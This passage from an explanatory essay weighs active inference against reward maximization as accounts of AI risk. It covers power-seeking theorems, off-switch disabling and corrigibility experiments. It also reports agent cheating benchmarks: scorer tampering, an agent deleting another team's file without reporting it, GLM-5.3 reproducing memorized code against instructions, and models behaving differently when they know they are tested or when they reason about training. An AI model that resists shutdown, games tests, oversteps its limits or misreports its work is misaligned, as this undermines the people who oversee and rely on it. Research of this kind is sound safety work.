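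Part of the problem is that the bell curve treats large deviations as extremely bad. An engineer could choose a curve that falls off more slowly. With a Cauchy distribution of half-width 0.5, the penalty for finding the room at 5°C is only ln 901, or 6.8. Counting preferences alone, the first generator then reduces the expected penalty by 0.006 and isn't worth buying. This agent would give disasters much less weight, so it would be less likely to fortify the control room but also less careful about frozen pipes.

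Limited resources can make an agent favor survival even if its designers gave it no goal except collecting reward. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards add to or subtract from a budget and who must stop when the budget reaches zero. An agent with many steps left would lose its future rewards if it ran out, so it may choose a safer action over one with a higher expected immediate reward.

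Near the end it may do the opposite. In their example, an AI assistant has one answer left and 10 points of its user's goodwill. A moderate answer has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 20. An extremely detailed answer has a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 percent chance of losing 100. The moderate answer is better for the user, averaging 7 points against 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so for the assistant the averages are 8 and 9, and it gives the extremely detailed answer. Christov-Moore and colleagues hoped that agents that can die would avoid irreversible gambles. These results suggest that such agents may also take reckless gambles when other people would bear most of the loss.

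### Control as a goal

Some alternatives to reward make the problem worse. One is empowerment, the ability to reach many different futures, which Christov-Moore and colleagues recommend as a guide for agents that aim to keep themselves going. If an agent has four outcomes within reach, a 0.2 chance of shutdown lowers its average empowerment from 1.39 to 1.11, so an agent that maximizes empowerment disables its off switch. It does this even if the chance of shutdown is tiny, as long as disabling the switch doesn't reduce its empowerment in some other way.

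Empowerment is close to what alignment theorists mean by power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats many supposedly separate instrumental goals, including self-preservation, resources and open options, as forms of power-seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the idea of power precise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their definition as

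Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, and V*(s) is the most reward it could collect from there onward. R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. If the agent can move to any of n states and stay there, and the reward for each is a random number between 0 and 1, its power is n/(n + 1). With one state available, as after shutdown, power is 1/2, and with four it is 4/5.

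Under this definition, power is useful for many goals, and an agent seeks it only if its own goal calls for it. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment seeks control as an end in itself, so predicting this doesn't require a theorem about instrumental convergence. The resemblance between power and empowerment matters because some researchers offer empowerment as a gentler motive than reward. It may be gentler than maximizing paperclips when a robot depends on a human partner, but it sets no level of control that would be enough.

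### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorem applies to agents that follow the best possible policy for their reward function. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped that requirement. Their result covers any decision-making procedure that is "retargetable" and has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or the reward function used in training. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every setting that makes it favor the first can be rearranged to make it favor the second.

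They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so most of the assignments favor staying alive. Under the general theorem, if each setting that favors the first set of outcomes has n rearrangements that favor the second, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings favor the second set as favor the first.

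An agent doesn't have to maximize anything to be retargetable. An agent that reads a number from one to six and dies only on a one is retargetable, and so is one that picks an outcome at random. An agent that walks into the ghost whatever its setting is not. Turner and Tadepalli also analyzed *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which an early learning algorithm never leaves the first room. Changing the rewards can't make it leave, so it isn't retargetable in the relevant sense. A better explorer can leave to fetch a sword if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks.

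The Pac-Man argument also applies to active inference agents. When an agent can reach every outcome with certainty, the outcome with the highest prior preference has the lowest expected free energy. Assigning preferences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three outcomes in every possible order gives six arrangements, and the agent again dies in two and survives in four.

A similar count can explain why an agent with no interest in survival disables its off switch. Suppose it has equal prior preferences for 100 states, and it is on in 99 of them and off in one. If it is equally likely to be in any of the 99 while it is on, it has the same preferences about the switch as the agent with a preference of 0.99 for being on, so it disables the switch. With a 0.2 chance of shutdown, it does this if there are at least 13 equally preferred ways of being on.

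Thorstad criticizes this sort of argument by distinguishing three claims: that power might help with many goals, that many agents might pursue it, and that many agents might pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third supports a prediction of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems mostly concern staying switched on and keeping options open, and an agent could do both to a modest degree without harming anyone.

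Thorstad (2024) also argues, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that agents act on the goals they have, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines an agent that could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a good person's values would favor one of the last three, but we don't expect a good person to do any of them. To forecast behavior by counting goals, we need a reason to think that designers and training could easily have produced the rearranged goals.

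His cleverest objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting one sheep, then two, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either designers can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will see that the sheep are all much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

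The same thing happens to the active inference agent with 99 ways of being on. If its designers describe being off as 99 sheep-counting states, and it spreads itself evenly over them after shutdown, its preference for being on falls to 0.5. Leaving the switch alone then scores 0.193 and disabling it 0.693, so it leaves the switch alone. The effect of equal preferences therefore depends on how the designers divide the world into states. But an engineer who builds an active inference agent has to write the preferences down or train them, and could set the preference for being off to 0.5 directly.

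Thorstad's criticism is convincing against anyone who reads the theorems as estimates of probability, but Turner and Tadepalli don't claim that much. They say their results don't prove we will build AI that seeks power over the world, and they list aligned AI and AI that isn't retargetable among the exceptions. They do speculate that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function, and Thorstad is right that this goes well beyond the proofs. However, their result refutes the idea that only maximizers tend to seek power, which is the idea that matters for the dispute with active inference.

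Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in the counting argument. As Thorstad explains, they considered only reward functions that would lead to the best behavior during training, and assumed that an agent was equally likely to learn any of them. For each function that favors shutdown in a new situation, there are many equally likely variants that don't. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, even though "steal albino snakes" is consistent with everything in their experience. Modern AI systems also generalize from familiar cases to new ones, so equal likelihood is a poor assumption. But generalizing well most of the time is less reassuring when an agent gets only one chance to respond correctly to a catastrophe.

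An older theorem about resources, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, shows that an agent that doesn't care about some region of the world will strip that region if doing so yields resources it can use to gain more utility elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning. An agent that has met all its set points has less to gain elsewhere, so under the theorem it has a reason to take resources only when they make its position more secure.

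### A fixed objective and a capable agent

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* bases its account of the danger on how hard it is to say what we want. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then finds the policy that scores highest.

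The definition of catastrophe relies on two baselines. The first is what people get from an agent that knows nothing, such as an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. The second is what they get from a superbly capable agent with an arbitrary goal, which would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper assumes that the second is far worse, and calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. In slightly simplified form, the main theorem is

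information needed ≥ KL[t || u] / a

where t is the threshold and u is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, both treated as probabilities. The attainability a is the greatest chance, for any specific outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem gives the least information about the designer's true preferences that the objective must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold.

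If t is 0.5, u is 0.01 and a is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is a lot but not impossible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers much more extreme values. Specifying one safe future in full might take terabytes, and because any particular future is probably unachievable, the designer would need to specify millions or billions of alternatives.

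The paper's example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is to reduce outages and pass regular safety simulations. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, it loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent agent could do little damage because nobody would accept its changes to the code. The designers could forbid these tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

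The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Thorstad's snake is also a good objection to this assumption. A second theorem allows the agent to generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. The bound stays large if even a whole group of outcomes is hard to bring about. People's values probably have more structure than that, so the true requirement could be considerably smaller.

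An active inference agent with sharp, fixed preferences over outcomes chooses the way a maximizer does, so the theorem covers it when the other conditions hold. An agent with vaguer preferences tries to match a distribution over outcomes, which the theorem doesn't cover. But someone still has to specify that distribution, and if most of its probability falls on futures that nobody has thought about, an agent that matches it will probably produce one of them.

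The paper's third theorem is more favorable to moderation. It applies to an agent that is penalized, by KL divergence, for departing from a harmless default policy. Under a mild condition, even an objective that contains very little information about people's wishes can improve on the default if optimization pressure is low enough. Kuhn's limited maximizer has a similar penalty, but on outcomes instead of policies, and under some conditions it has the same objective as an active inference agent. So a vague preference could protect people if it keeps the agent close to behavior already known to be harmless. The agent would also achieve less, which gives its developers a reason to increase the pressure.

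All three theorems concern an objective that never changes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests that an agent could do better by asking its designer about uncertain outcomes and revising its objective. An active inference agent that kept learning what people want would fall outside the theorems because its objective would change, and so would a reward maximizer that did the same.

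## What existing AI systems show

The theorems and worked examples describe agents whose preferences somebody has written down exactly. Real systems are messier. Researchers have built active inference agents that learn from experience, and companies now train language models to carry out long tasks on their own. Their behavior is some evidence about which description fits them.

### An active inference agent that plays games

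VERSES, the company behind the white paper, has an agent called AXIOM that learns simple video games from the picture on the screen. Heins and colleagues (2025, *AXIOM*) designed it to assume that a scene consists of objects. One part of the program groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types by color and shape. A third keeps a list of simple motions, such as a ball flying freely or a paddle moving left. The last part uses an object's position, its nearest neighbor and the player's action to predict how the object will move next and whether the player will gain or lose points.

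AXIOM adds a new category when something happens that its existing ones don't explain. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge similar categories. For example, if it has lost points when the ball hit the bottom of the screen in a few different places, it can learn that it loses points when the ball hits anywhere along the bottom.

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two strong reinforcement learners on ten games that a person can pick up in minutes. BBF learns which actions pay off without building a model of the game, while DreamerV3 learns a model with a large neural network. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each game. These are the average total scores over ten runs, with an extra column for a version of AXIOM that doesn't value information gain:

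| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

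The full version of AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, tied with the better of them in two, and came last in the other two, Cross and Drive. It needed at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. The reinforcement learners eventually improved at the games they had failed to learn in 10,000 steps, so the result is about speed of learning.

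AXIOM's observations include points, which it learns to predict just as it learns to predict where the ball will go. To choose its actions, it predicts the results of many possible sequences and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. That score combines information gain with a term that Heins and colleagues label "Utility", which favors sequences that AXIOM predicts will earn points. In active inference terms, game reward is the agent's preferred observation.

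With AXIOM, VERSES has built something close to what its white paper called a special case, an agent with one very important expectation, called reward. The games' designers decided what would earn points, and Wen hoped active inference would make that kind of work unnecessary. AXIOM may also be closer to a reward-seeker than many systems trained by reinforcement learning. It searches for reward every time it plans, while Turner argues that those systems need not aim at reward.

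The version without information gain is even closer to a reward maximizer. It had a higher average score than the full version in eight of the ten games and beat both reinforcement learners in nine. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and information gain might help over a longer period of play. Heins and colleagues explain that it can lead the agent into situations that are informative but lose it points. Removing the ability to merge categories had a much larger effect in some games, with AXIOM's average falling from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM's success is therefore good evidence for building in assumptions about objects, but weak evidence for the objective that distinguishes active inference from reward maximization.

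AXIOM's readability could be useful for safety. Wen conceded that the preferences of most active inference programs are hard to read, but AXIOM's model consists largely of positions, colors and shapes, so researchers can plot the future it predicts and the places where it predicts losing points. It is unknown whether a model this readable could handle a world less tidy than these games. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the basic assumptions by hand and haven't tested AXIOM on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning.

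The games also don't test whether AXIOM would engage in reward hacking or resist being switched off. A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such test of any active inference agent, so the predictions that these agents will be safer on either count still lack direct evidence.

Researchers have run these tests on other kinds of agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way of rewriting an agent's goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. In a small grid world, reinforcement learners with rewritten goals usually accepted shutdown. Learners with the original goal almost never did, even when they got a large extra reward for accepting updates. In another experiment, a language model had to do coding tasks that it could pass only by exploiting the tests. It cheated about as often with the rewritten goal as without it (92.2 and 91.7 percent), but with the rewritten goal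 it no longer tried to avoid shutdown in order to cheat. An agent can therefore cheat without resisting shutdown, so researchers would need to test an active inference agent for both.

### Language models and the missing loop

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that today's language models are an unusual example of active inference agents, although nobody designed them to be. A language model's sensory input is its training text, which the paper compares to overhearing human conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and group of speakers. Someone who heard a woman draw her sword and denounce heretics would have to consider whether this was history, a fantasy story or a video game. Kulveit and his co-authors think such input helps to explain why language models make things up.

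Language models also act, in the sense that their output changes the world. People publish it, follow the plans in it and feed it into other software. But in 2023 companies trained a new generation only about once a year, and most of the previous generation's effects never entered the training data, so the models had little chance to learn from the effects of their actions.

In his interview with Filan, Kulveit responded to the objection that a language model already seems to have a closed loop, because it reads every word it writes. He agreed that this was a closed loop, but compared it to a short-term memory that the system never stores. Most of a model's concepts come from its initial training on text, during which it takes no actions.

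Kulveit and colleagues listed three ways the loop could close. A model's output could end up in its successor's training data, developers could fine-tune later versions on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously while in use. They expected developers to tighten the loop for commercial reasons, which they predicted would make language models more like agents. A model would learn to change the world to match its predictions and would become more aware of itself. They compared a model without the loop to a person who sees only the feeds from dozens of security cameras and has to work out which person on the screens is them, which is quickest to do by waving a hand.

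It is less clear where such a system's preferences would come from. Kulveit told Filan that initial training gives a language model nothing like an animal's fixed expectation of a normal body temperature. Later training, he said, is meant to make some beliefs fixed, such as beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan pointed out that people can undo a large model's safety training for less than $100. Kulveit replied that human expectations work quite differently, since they are present from the start and shape everything a person learns. If he is right, the comparison with animals gives us little reason to expect a language model to keep its good preferences.

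Developers have since closed much of the loop between a model's actions and its learning. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, describes reinforcement learning methods that let the model learn from long and varied interactions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the developer trained the later GLM-5.3 with a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces in which the model attempts assigned tasks. During such training, a model can run a program, see it fail, try something else, and be changed by the result. It still doesn't learn continuously from its effects on the real world.

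Kulveit and his co-authors were right that companies would do this, and language models have become much more like agents. But that doesn't confirm their explanation. They expected prediction error alone to produce a drive to change the world, "without intentional effort to make the models more agent-like". Developers have in fact worked hard to make models more agent-like, and they have used reward to do it. The same training gives a model the experience of acting and rewards it for succeeding, so we can't tell from the results which of the two made it more like an agent.

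Kulveit told Filan that one could read the equations of active inference as reinforcement learning with added terms for information, and that his preference for active inference was perhaps aesthetic. His more substantial reason was that a model's initial training is hard to describe as reinforcement learning, because there is no reward at that stage.

### How often agents cheat

Both the utility-maximizer and active inference descriptions can be made to fit almost any behavior afterward, so it is more useful to compare what each would have led us to expect beforehand. In the case of reward hacking, an agent that aims at reward should cheat whenever cheating would increase its reward and it expects to get away with it.

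Self-evidencing leads to a similar expectation for a different reason. Filan asked Kulveit why someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup doesn't just look at a picture of their hand holding one. Kulveit answered that such convincing pictures are rare. He mentioned experiments in which people come to feel that a rubber hand is their own when someone touches it and their hidden real hand at the same time. If convincing illusions were easy to make, he said, people might fall into "wireheading traps" more often, settling for the signal of success. Such illusions are often easy for software agents to make, because a report that all tests have passed is only text.

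In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

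Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

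Both descriptions would have predicted that some agents cheat, but not a nearly eightyfold difference between models that developers trained in broadly similar ways. People worried about reward did predict the cheating earlier and more plainly. Kiefer expects reward hacking to get worse with intelligence, other things being equal, yet some of the most capable models cheated least, presumably because their developers worked harder to prevent it. For anyone deciding which agent to trust, the details of its training clearly matter more than whether we call it a reward maximizer or an active inference agent.

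The deleted file is a slightly different kind of failure. The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes between being able to explain an action's consequences and giving them weight when choosing. An agent that has struggled for a long time to get past an obstacle may still be able to explain the consequences but give them no weight. We would expect this if training scores only the task, since the agent never experiences the effects on the other team. In Kulveit's terms, the feedback loop is closed only around the task.

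Models may also cheat less in tests than they would elsewhere. The LessWrong writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same statement lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

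Reward maximization predicts the direction of the change, because a reward-seeker that expected graders to punish cheating would behave this way. Self-evidencing predicts it only if the model has learned to expect itself to behave well specifically during tests. Alternatively, the model may simply have inferred from the added sentence what the user cared about.

Measured rates of cheating also depend on how cheating is defined and who or what reviews the runs. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or if the rules explicitly prohibit it. It uses a language model to review the record of each run, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

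Prediction plays a more distinctive role in a test of GLM-5.3 by the security company Irregular. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs the testers examined. Using this code broke no rule in those runs. In separate tests, the instructions prohibited the model from reproducing memorized code, but it repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

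We would expect this under either description. A system trained to predict text recites familiar text by default, and a reward for correct answers would strengthen that tendency. Irregular warned that rewarding such answers in training may teach a model to ignore instructions.

InternetUA also mentions a study that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. The active inference picture seems helpful here. If later training works by settling a model's beliefs about what sort of assistant it is, then rewarding it for cheating could teach it that it is the sort that cheats, and it would behave accordingly even where that earns no reward. Reward maximization predicts that misbehavior will spread only to situations where misbehavior is rewarded. An experiment that separated the two kinds of situation would be useful.

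### Reasoning about training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. An agent interested only in its present score would have no reason to do this. The model considered, for example, that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehavior and make it more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. The researchers, who work at Apollo Research, which tests AI for scheming, noticed this reasoning while reading records of standard tests of the model's behavior. They had not tried to elicit it, and nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models.

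Suppose cheating on a task earns 1 point and honest work earns 0.8. An agent that cares only about its score on this task cheats, no matter how training changes it afterward. Now suppose that rewarding it for cheating would make its successor one percentage point more likely to cheat on each of 1,000 later tasks. That is ten extra cases of cheating on average, and an agent that cares about them may well give up the 0.2 points to avoid them.

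The assumption that a model maximizes the reward for the task at hand therefore would not have predicted GLM-5.3's reasoning. Self-evidencing would have predicted it, at least in outline, because an agent that acts to confirm its model of itself has a reason to care what it will become. Kulveit and his co-authors had also written that successive models must be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another for the loop to close. But a utility maximizer with goals for the future would reason the same way. Omohundro and Bostrom both expected agents to protect their goals from change, and Turner's trash-collecting robot leaves its reward button alone for much the same reason. The finding counts against one narrow version of the maximizer picture but fits the classic argument for AI risk very well.

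Højmark and Newman think the reasoning probably developed out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, together with elaborate reasoning about how tests and training work. OpenAI saw this reasoning about tests and training in its own models by the end of a period of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in a test or in training. A model could correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the way to get rewarded was to follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. Kulveit and his co-authors had predicted that closing the loop would increase self-awareness, and this looks like an example. A reward-seeker would also have good reason to learn how its graders work.

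In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way. It might behave well during training so that training wouldn't change its goals, then pursue them afterward. GLM-5.3 also broke an explicit rule to get correct answers in Irregular's tests, so reasoning about what kind of agent to be evidently doesn't ensure good behavior.

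Some reasoning of this kind would be harder to interpret. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but thinks its graders expect another. It gives the expected answer because it reasons that doing so will prevent training from removing its honesty.

Reward maximization would predict the answer, because the expected answer is presumably the one that scores well, so the answer alone can't show which explanation is right. But reward maximization doesn't account for the concern about honesty. Goal preservation does, since Bostrom would expect that concern from an agent that valued honesty and foresaw a change in its values. Self-evidencing makes conflicting predictions. A model that expects itself to be honest should say what it believes now, but it should also try to remain honest later, and here it can't do both.

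Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for this kind of reasoning throughout a model's training, not only in the finished model. This could also help distinguish reward-seeking from self-evidencing. If the reasoning appears only after a model starts to receive rewards, reward is the more likely source. Kulveit and his co-authors would have a much stronger case if it also appeared in a model that had learned to predict the results of its own actions but had never received a reward.
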